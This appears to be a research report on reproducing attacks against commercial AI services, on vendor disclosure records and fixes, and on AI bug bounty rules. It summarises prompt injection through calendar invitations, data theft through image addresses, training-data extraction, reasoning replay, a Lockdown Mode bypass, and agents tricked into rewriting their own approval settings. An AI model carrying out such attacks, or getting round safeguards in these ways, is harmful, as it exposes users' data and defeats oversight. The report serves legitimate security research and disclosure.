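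The team tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which many companies host. The team found none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. This supports OpenAI's promise about fixed snapshots, but only for models that return log-probabilities, and it is not evidence about ChatGPT's filters. The team found two suspected changes across four Microsoft Azure endpoints, including one on GPT-4o.

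Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. When the team asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Some changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint, for example, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that detects model changes from the output text alone. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The method uses very short prompts whose two most likely first tokens have almost equal logits, and sends them at the lowest available temperature. If a change to the model raises one of the logits by 0.01, the odds barely move at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so the output switches from a mixture of the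 two tokens to one.

Each check sends five prompts three times each, and every prompt has two equally likely output tokens. A single prompt gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five do so by chance in only about one check in 1,000. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect that began on 29 January and sent requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

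The team selected inexpensive endpoints, so these results don't show how often the leading commercial models change. The method also requires a visible first token, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as many leading commercial models do.

Researchers could run harmless prompts alongside an attack and compare the results with earlier ones. If the attack fails but the harmless prompts give the same results as before, the model probably hasn't changed, which makes a new filter or chance a more likely explanation for the failure. If the harmless prompts give different results, something in the system has changed, though not necessarily to stop the attack.

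### When the vendor retires the model

Once a vendor withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat an attack on it. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 software-engineering papers from two 2024 conferences, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team got five studies running, partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. Retired models were an obstacle for five of the 18. This was the only common obstacle specific to commercial models, since others, such as missing files and incompatible software versions, can affect any computational research.

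One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. A team that repeated the test 15 times got 56% at best. The paper didn't name the GPT-4 snapshot it used, so the team had to choose one and couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or came from a different version.

Outsiders can't repeat an attack on a model that the vendor has retired, such as the extraction of the last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models. Saved outputs preserve some of the evidence. For example, a reader can still check that text attributed to ChatGPT matches a web page. But the match doesn't prove that ChatGPT produced the text, because someone could have copied it from the page. The reader has to trust the researchers' records unless the vendor confirms the result.

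### How much to publish

The exact prompts and code that let another researcher repeat an attack also let anyone else use it. Waiting for a fix before publishing reduces this danger, but readers may then be unable to repeat the attack on the live product.

Some researchers publish only part of their method. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives the scoring rules, models and test dates but describes the prompts only in abstract form. Readers can assess the experiment's design, but they can't run the same test. If their own prompts fail, they can't know whether that counts against the original result.

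A harmless target makes it safer to publish results. Souly and colleagues chose test questions whose answers anyone could find online within an hour, so publishing a model's answers reveals little new information. Evertz and colleagues used a secret key that has no value outside the experiment. The attack can still be dangerous, since a prompt that extracts a planted key might also extract a real one. Researchers can publish the full attack for an open model and share the commercial version only with the vendor and a few independent testers, though an attacker may be able to adapt the open version.

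### What a paper should record

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) treats disclosures such as the model version as requirements and methodological choices such as baselines as recommendations. For an attack on a commercial service, the most useful records are:

| Record | What it helps a later researcher decide |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, and whether access was through the API, website or a reseller | Whether both tests used the same system |
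| Dates of the tests | Which updates or faults could have affected the result |
| Temperature, system prompt, tools and other settings | Whether the conditions matched |
| Number of attempts, including failures, and the definition of success | Whether the difference could be chance |
| Raw outputs | Whether the original successes hold up under another judge |
| Results of the same attack on an open model | Whether the method works when the model hasn't changed |

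Papers often omit basic details. Only 29 of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined reported the temperature, and eight didn't identify the model beyond a general label such as "ChatGPT". In the few studies the team could run, naming the exact model snapshot was not associated with better reproducibility. But without that name, nobody can tell whether a failed repeat used the same model.

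Test dates do not fully substitute for an exact model version. Schwarz gives test dates of 20 August to 10 September 2025, used a fresh session for each trial, and reports confidence intervals. But he lists one of the models only as "gpt-4o", a name that covers all three GPT-4o snapshots in the table above.

A parallel test on an open model is especially useful because anyone can keep a copy of the weights and check the method after the commercial product has changed or disappeared. It can't show that the attack worked on that product. Papers also need to identify the exact version of an open model, because results can differ between versions. In the secret-key test, Evertz and colleagues extracted the key from Ollama's 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B in 15.5% of attempts, and from TheBloke's 4-bit version of the same model in 58.2%.

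## What vendors changed after researchers told them

Someone who retries an attack and fails can rarely tell whether the vendor fixed anything. The researchers who reported the attack have more evidence, because they know when the vendor heard about it and often what it replied. Some also retried the attack afterwards.

### The disclosure record

| Attack | Vendor | Date of report | Answer | Change | Later test |
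|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one word | OpenAI | 30 August 2023 | Discussed it with the researchers | Blocked the prompt by 28 November | Failed for journalists |
| Logit bias | OpenAI, Google | December 2023 | OpenAI confirmed the results | Limited its use with log-probabilities (OpenAI on 3 March 2024) | None reported; still possible at higher cost |
| Personal details sent in a picture's address | Mistral | 9 September 2024 | Rated it medium severity | Stopped loading outside pictures on 13 September | Failed for the researchers |
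| The same | ChatGLM | 18 September 2024 | Said on 18 October that work had begun | None by 21 October | Still open on 21 October |
| Calendar invitations | Google | 22 February 2025 | Asked for 90 days | Added several defences by 26 June | Google tested them itself; a different invitation attack worked later |
| Text in shrunken pictures | Google, Genspark | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
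| Whole books | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | 9 September 2025 | All but xAI acknowledged it | None reported | Still worked on some systems on 9 December |
| Altered pictures | xAI | 3 February 2026 | None | None reported | None reported |
| Replayed reasoning blocks | Reasoning-model vendors | May 2026 | Acknowledged no security implications | None reported | Worked in July |
| Reasoning copied out by a weaker model | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | By August 2026 | All acknowledged it | Not described | Failed for the researchers |
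| Lockdown Mode bypass | OpenAI | By 18 September 2026 | Told Check Point about the fix | Removed two popup permissions | Failed for Check Point |

Vendors have also reduced the information that leaks through network traffic and response times. Several now pad streamed replies, and by late 2025 OpenAI no longer shared a cache between unrelated customers who used its service directly. Neither change stopped the leak it addressed completely.

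### The blocked "poem" prompt

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. They wrote that the company had patched the attack by then. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the attack, in which ChatGPT refused to keep repeating "poem". OpenAI didn't immediately comment, and the refusal doesn't show whether the company had added a filter or trained the model to decline.

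Either way, the repair was narrow, since the attacks published later with two-token phrases and fine-tuning still brought out memorized text.

### Repairs to a single feature

Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable to the logit-bias attack. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after the 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI did so soon afterwards, on 3 March 2024.

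During the delay, malicious attackers could have exploited the weakness. Finlayson and colleagues, who had found it independently, used it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in February, while the settings still worked together.

Both companies limited the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but still possible.

According to the *Imprompter* project page, the researchers told Mistral on 9 September 2024 that Le Chat could send a user's personal details to an attacker in the web address of an image. Four days later, Mistral stopped Le Chat from loading images from other websites, and the researchers confirmed that the fix worked. Users who tried the attack then saw a placeholder instead of the image. The model apparently still wrote the address in response to the malicious string, but the browser no longer opened it.

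OpenAI's fix for the Lockdown Mode bypass was similarly specific. The company removed the two permissions that had let popups open from ChatGPT's web-page preview and escape its restrictions (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*). Check Point retried its technique and found that it no longer worked.

That didn't make the preview safe in general. About a week before Check Point published its findings, the company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same component. A victim who opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different.

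### Defences built around the model

Google could not stop the calendar attack on Gemini by switching off a single setting, because reading invitations is part of the assistant's purpose. Nassi and colleagues reported the attack through Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and also asked several Google employees to pass the report on. Google requested 90 days, met the researchers on 6 March, and sent a statement on 26 June for them to include in the paper.

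By then Google had made Gemini ask users to confirm more sensitive actions, handle web addresses more strictly, and use classifiers to look for malicious instructions. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them working. It also said that it had made the repairs a high priority and had tested the new defences extensively.

The changes Google made after the earlier study did not stop a later attack. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a report that the security company Miggo published on 19 January. Its researchers put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation and could then use Gemini to get private meeting data. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack got past active security warnings despite Google's changes. Google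 then added more protections.

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, and OpenAI introduced measures that blocked it. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware then got around those measures with modest effort and named the revived attack ZombieAgent.

A defence in one product may also be missing from another. In June 2025, Google told Nassi and colleagues that Gemini asked for confirmation more often. Two months later, Trail of Bits published an attack that stole calendar data through Gemini CLI, where Zapier's default configuration approved every action in advance. Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit consent before text in an image can start a sensitive action. It doesn't report when it told Google or Genspark about the attack, or what they replied.

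### Books and altered pictures

In their study of whole books, Ahmed and colleagues were among the few researchers to retest their attack when the embargo ended. They notified four vendors on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper doesn't name those systems, so readers can't tell whether any of the vendors had effectively fixed the problem.

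The one change the researchers noticed was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface on 29 November. That model had reproduced the most text, but its removal may have been unrelated to the research, since vendors routinely withdraw old models and Anthropic isn't reported to have linked the removal to the books. The researchers also mention only the chat interface, while their experiments had used the API.

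Zhang and colleagues reported their findings on altered pictures to xAI because Grok answers questions about pictures on X, where many people can see the replies. They used xAI's public channel for security reports on 3 February 2026, offered to wait two months, and heard nothing. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also misread the pictures, but the paper doesn't mention notifying those companies.

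Even a willing vendor would have had trouble fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers have repeatedly proposed defences against altered pictures and then seen others break them:

- In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting altered pictures.
- In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference and got around seven.
- In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the more recent defences they tested.

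Training a model on altered pictures is a more reliable defense, but it is harder to do with large models and tends to make them less accurate on ordinary pictures.

A partial defence may not help much either. Suppose it has an independent 95% chance of stopping each altered picture, and a dishonest seller can test pictures privately before posting one. By testing 14 pictures, the seller has a 51% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

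Zhang and colleagues expect changes to the surrounding system to help more. Assistants could explain what they see in a picture, which might reveal the mistake, and platforms could limit how widely an assistant's verdicts spread. Cameras could also attach cryptographic proof of where a picture came from.

### Two reports about encrypted reasoning

Vendors of reasoning models received two reports of much the same weakness in 2026 and responded to them differently. Green reported in May that customers could replay encrypted reasoning blocks outside their original conversations. According to Panfilov and colleagues, he said the vendors did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks."

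Panfilov and colleagues then sent a fuller report to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model vendors acknowledged it. The attacks had worked in early July, but by August the team could no longer carry out the same attacks at any of the three companies. The paper doesn't describe what each company changed, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The obvious difference between the reports is that Green mostly failed to read the contents of the blocks, while Panfilov and colleagues recovered whole reasoning texts, some containing customers' passwords.

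The stronger evidence probably influenced the vendors, but the record doesn't prove it. Green had published his findings by then, which may also have put pressure on them. They might also have started work in May without telling him.

### Does the location of the fault predict the repair?

Vendors seem likely to act quickly when the fault is in one feature of the interface or when their own secrets are leaking, and slowly when the cause lies in the model. Several cases fit this pattern. Mistral took four days to turn off external images. The sign-on flaw in the Hacktron break-in did not involve a model, and OpenAI fixed it about 14 hours after the first report. The slower cases include the book attack, which still worked after its embargo ended, and altered images, for which nobody has reported a fix.

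The clearest counterexample is ChatGLM, from the same study as Mistral's quick repair. The researchers told the ChatGLM team on 18 September 2024 that its assistant also loaded pictures from addresses the model had written. They got an answer a month later, after several attempts through different channels. The flaw was still open on 21 October. The same feature was at fault in both products, so something else must have caused the delay, such as how the vendor handled reports or how much it relied on the feature.

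Software flaws around AI agents can also stay open for months. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a series of posts about prompt injection by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and found that an alarming number of the reported flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Some of the attacks made a coding agent rewrite its own settings so that it would no longer ask before using dangerous tools. A vendor could prevent that without solving prompt injection, for instance by stopping the agent from editing those settings.

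Vendors may also be slow to fix leaks of their own secrets. OpenAI took about three months to restrict logit bias, a single setting that exposed information the company had deliberately withheld. One possible reason is that customers were using the setting for legitimate purposes. Green's report also concerned vendors' secrets, and he could not point to any repair that resulted from it.

OpenAI blocked the known prompt for the repetition attack within 90 days, even though the attack's causes lay in the model.

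Too few dates are known to compare how quickly vendors made repairs. The time between report and repair is known for Mistral and roughly known for OpenAI's change to logit bias. Only an upper limit is known for the repetition attack (90 days) and the calendar invitations (124 days). Deadlines also make the comparison harder, since a vendor given 90 days may use all of them even if the work takes a week.

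Published accounts give more detail about what vendors changed than about how quickly they changed it. Where details of the repair are known, the vendor restricted a feature, added a check or asked the user for confirmation. None of the accounts describes a vendor removing memorized text from a model or making a model reliably ignore instructions in a web page. Such repairs can remove the cause of an attack if it lies in a feature, but if it lies in the model, they block only one route, and other researchers often find another.

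Lockdown Mode takes this approach about as far as it can go. For users who choose the setting, OpenAI turns off even Deep Research and Agent Mode, which makes the assistant much less useful. Other users keep those features but face more risk. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying the loss is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

### What a response says about the danger

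A vendor's response can be good evidence that an attack is real. OpenAI, which knew the true dimensions of its models, confirmed that Carlini and colleagues had calculated them correctly. Mistral acknowledged the flaw in Le Chat before fixing it. A vendor's response is weaker evidence that an attack matters in practice, because vendors have other reasons to act or to do nothing.

A vendor's response depends partly on how difficult the fix is and how much it would take away from users. Mistral rated the flaw only medium severity but fixed it in four days, probably because few users would miss pictures from outside websites. The remedy was also well known. Willison wrote that all chat interfaces should restrict such pictures. By contrast, a vendor that wanted to stop altered pictures from misleading its assistant would have to solve a research problem or stop accepting pictures. If it does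 nothing, that is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks the attack is.

Vendors also make changes because of publicity. A vendor that has agreed on a publication date with researchers has a reason to have something to announce by then, whatever it thinks of the risk. Google asked Nassi and colleagues to publish its statement that the defences were already in place.

A fix also doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. OpenAI closed the hidden connection from ChatGPT's code environment on 20 February 2026, and Check Point Research published its account of it on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the connection, and Duggan says the same of the Lockdown Mode bypass. OpenAI was right to fix both, since either could have caused harm.

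A vendor's silence is even harder to interpret. xAI didn't answer Zhang and colleagues, and it is the only one of the four vendors not listed as acknowledging the book report. It also didn't reply when Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes to its models. These inquiries had little in common, which suggests that xAI's silence reflects how it handles outside reports more than its view of altered pictures. Nassi and colleagues contacted Google employees as well as the bug bounty programme, so they didn't depend on a single channel.

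The published cases are also a selected sample. Researchers rarely write a paper about an attack that failed, or about a flaw the vendor fixed before they could report it. They also choose which vendors to tell, and may publish only some of the replies. In the studies of prediction services from 2016 to 2020, researchers mostly state that they notified the vendors but don't include any reply. So the share of successful repairs in the table can't show how often vendors fix the flaws researchers report. Measuring that would require the vendors' own records of every report they received, including the ones they rejected.

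## Which research findings vendors accept as vulnerabilities

Many AI companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and publish lists of what they will and won't pay for. These lists are a more reliable guide to what a vendor considers a security problem than its response to a single report, which may depend on who read it.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that did, nine accepted model extraction and one excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, and eight excluded them.

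### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

All four companies changed their rules in 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI changed the most. According to TechTarget, its 2023 programme treated the content of prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope" unless there was a directly verifiable security impact. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, for safety and abuse, which accepts some attacks that work entirely through what a model reads and writes (OpenAI, 2026).

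Google (2023) published detailed criteria for AI flaws in October 2023. Two years later it moved them into a dedicated AI programme (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*), so the entries marked 2023 below may have changed. Microsoft added new types of flaw to its *Copilot Bounty Program* in January 2025 and awards for moderate-severity flaws in February, then removed "model manipulation" in September, according to the program's revision history. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid reporting programme and directed everyone to its paid one.

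| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered training text | Not named | Only sensitive, non-public text (2023) | Not named | Rated by how confidential the text is |
| Stolen model details | Yes, as proprietary information | Only exact details of a confidential model (2023) | Not named | Yes |
| Prompt injection with a harmful action | Yes | Yes | Not named; flaws in code count | Yes, if it affects another user |
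| Misread images | Not named | If they defeat a security control (2023) | Excluded as model responses | Rated highly only if they lead to data theft or privileged actions |
| Unwanted text | No | No | Not in the public bounty | Can be reported, but usually earns nothing |
| Proof | Injection must work at least 50% of the time | A believable route to harm (2023) | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Must work on the latest version |
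| Highest usual award for AI-specific flaws | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | No scale in the policy | $8,000 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and applies to severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggested fixes. OpenAI's programme for conventional security flaws pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT.

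Microsoft's award scale has a similar gap. A complete report of the most severe code injection earns $30,000, compared with $8,000 for the most severe "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much. A prompt injection that also fits a better-paid category gets the higher award, so how a researcher demonstrates the damage can affect the award more than the technique that caused it.

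Google also pays according to what an attack achieves. SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that the company's new programme excluded prompt injections but covered attacks that change a victim's account or data. Both can be true if a prompt injection counts only when it affects someone other than the attacker. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data ("rogue actions"), $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $5,000 for model theft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the $30,000 maximum includes multipliers for exceptional reports.

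The advertised maximums are a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total payouts for AI issues at just over $430,000 by October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $400,000 in awards from one invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April. If the total includes the event, almost all the money went to invited participants. Microsoft's 2026 bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for workplace documents and email, ran for just a month and was also open only to participants in a hacking event.

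### Which of the attacks would qualify

The table applies the vendors' published rules to the attacks in earlier sections. The results are interpretations of the rules' wording, not decisions by the vendors, and some of the attacks came before the rules.

| Attack | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training text from ChatGPT | Probably not | The confirmed text was already public |
| Whole books | No | Vendors treat it as a content or copyright issue |
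| Hidden dimension of OpenAI's models | Probably | OpenAI had kept it secret |
| Hidden reasoning copied out by a weaker model | Yes at OpenAI; unclear at Anthropic | OpenAI names leaked reasoning; Anthropic excludes model responses but accepts flaws in its infrastructure |
| Calendar invitations that controlled Gemini | Yes | They acted on the victim's devices and data |
| Hidden text in a shrunken picture | Yes, if it leads to theft | Reading hidden text harms nobody by itself |
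| Altered picture of a drug or watch | Probably not | The assistant only gives a wrong answer |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Yes | It let a user's chats leave ChatGPT |

Matching a model's output to web pages can confirm that it is training text only when that text is public. Google's 2023 criteria excluded public text, and Microsoft rates its recovery as low severity and pays nothing for it. Recovering a sensitive private document could qualify but would be much harder to confirm.

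Google's 2023 rule accepted model stealing as a vulnerability only if the attack extracted the exact architecture or weights. Carlini and colleagues found exact hidden dimensions, but recovered the last layer only up to an unknown transformation. Recovering the dimension therefore fits the rule better than recovering the layer, although the layer contains far more numbers.

OpenAI's rule on leaked reasoning was already in force when Green reported his findings in May 2026. The rule covers model output that contains proprietary information about reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues had obtained such output, but Green mostly had not.

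Altered images fit vendors' rules least well. An image that makes an assistant call a dangerous drug safe in pregnancy could lead to injury, but it doesn't change an account or expose data. OpenAI will consider unlisted flaws that create a direct path to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but nobody has such a step for altered images. Alterations that got prohibited images past content filters are more likely to qualify under Google's 2023 criteria, because a filter might count as a security control.

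### The reasons for excluding model behaviour

OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues are not individual bugs that it can fix directly. This is a good reason not to pay separately for every jailbreak, because many rewordings may exploit the same weakness, but it doesn't justify refusing reports, which OpenAI accepts through other channels. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVEs, the public identifiers used to track software flaws.

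Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact as a reason for not accepting findings as vulnerabilities. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such problems were hard to reproduce, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two cited the lack of a direct fix.

Requiring reproducibility is fair because models' answers vary between attempts. OpenAI's 50% threshold is more useful than a blanket exclusion because researchers can test against it, though it excludes less reliable attacks that would still be profitable for a criminal. Testing against the threshold also takes a decent number of trials, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many. An attack that works exactly half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts.

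Google prefers people to report content problems through the feedback button in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for diagnosis and retraining. Outside researchers often can't supply those details. However, the button is of little use to researchers who want to agree on a publication date with Google.

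Piao and colleagues reply that such arguments amount to admitting that vendors sell products they can never fix, at least not directly. They don't conclude that every bad answer belongs in a bounty programme, noting that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive writing. But they recommend that vendors at least track content problems, which made up 41% of the incidents they studied but were accepted as vulnerabilities by only 5% of vendors. The incidents came largely from news coverage, which probably overstates the share of visible problems such as misinformation.

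Anthropic has shown that a bounty for jailbreaks can work if the target is narrow enough. It excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but has paid invited researchers for "universal" ones, which defeat its safeguards across a range of dangerous requests. It first offered up to $15,000, then up to $25,000 in a later round that tested a new filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers were testing a particular defence that the company could then improve, which answers much of the objection that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs.

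### Permission to break the terms of service

AI vendors' terms of service generally forbid customers from reverse-engineering a model or getting around its safeguards, and many of the experiments in this report do one or the other. Even if an experiment harms nobody, the vendor could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

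Researchers can ask a vendor for permission before attacking its models, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI. OpenAI explains in its disclosure policy how other researchers can request authorization. Permission protects the researcher and makes it easier to confirm results, but it also lets the vendor decide which experiments take place.

A safe harbour is a standing promise not to punish good-faith research, so researchers don't have to ask permission each time. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts from suspension. The technical one matters because an automated system can block an account long before a lawyer sees the case.

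Anthropic makes the legal promise in its bounty policy of 7 May 2026. It will not take legal action over research that, in its sole judgment, follows the policy in good faith. The policy contains no matching promise about accounts, and several of its conditions sit badly with academic work:

- Researchers may not keep any data they collect, although saved outputs are often the only evidence that an attack on a model worked.
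- They must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, whereas academics usually publish after a fixed period such as 90 days.
- The programme excludes model responses, which leaves it unclear whether the promise covers someone who tests them.

In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe-harbour clause, which promises researchers legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. These clauses may not cover tests of a model's behaviour. Companies with mature security teams are probably more likely both to offer such clauses and to mention AI.

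### Finding someone to tell

A researcher with a finding outside the bounty rules may struggle to get it to the right people. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes reporting a jailbreak to three vendors. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, got no meaningful reply, and found no other way to report a jailbreak. He then emailed individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered and agreed to pass the report on.

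Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May gives a dedicated email address for jailbreaks near the end of a section on what the programme excludes, where someone with an excluded finding could easily miss it. Anthropic has since opened a separate route on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes, but describes it as being for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

Rivasseau reported his findings to OpenAI through a content form, and its support staff replied within days and passed them on. He reported the problem to Google twice through Gemini's feedback tool, the route Google recommends, and got no reply. One person's experience isn't enough to tell how often each vendor replies, and Google may have used the reports without answering.

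Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security, and a shared system for passing each report to every company affected. The shared system would help with attacks that transfer between models, such as Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures, and with flaws in products that run on another company's model. Microsoft, for example, tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so they have to work out which company's part of Copilot is at fault.

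Vendors have adopted some of this separately. OpenAI's 2026 programme covers more kinds of flaw than its first, and HackerOne's policy records now include a field for an AI safe harbour. The field is blank in Anthropic's May 2026 record, which uses the company's own wording instead. The four vendors still have separate forms, definitions and addresses, so a researcher whose attack works on all of their models has to report it four times.
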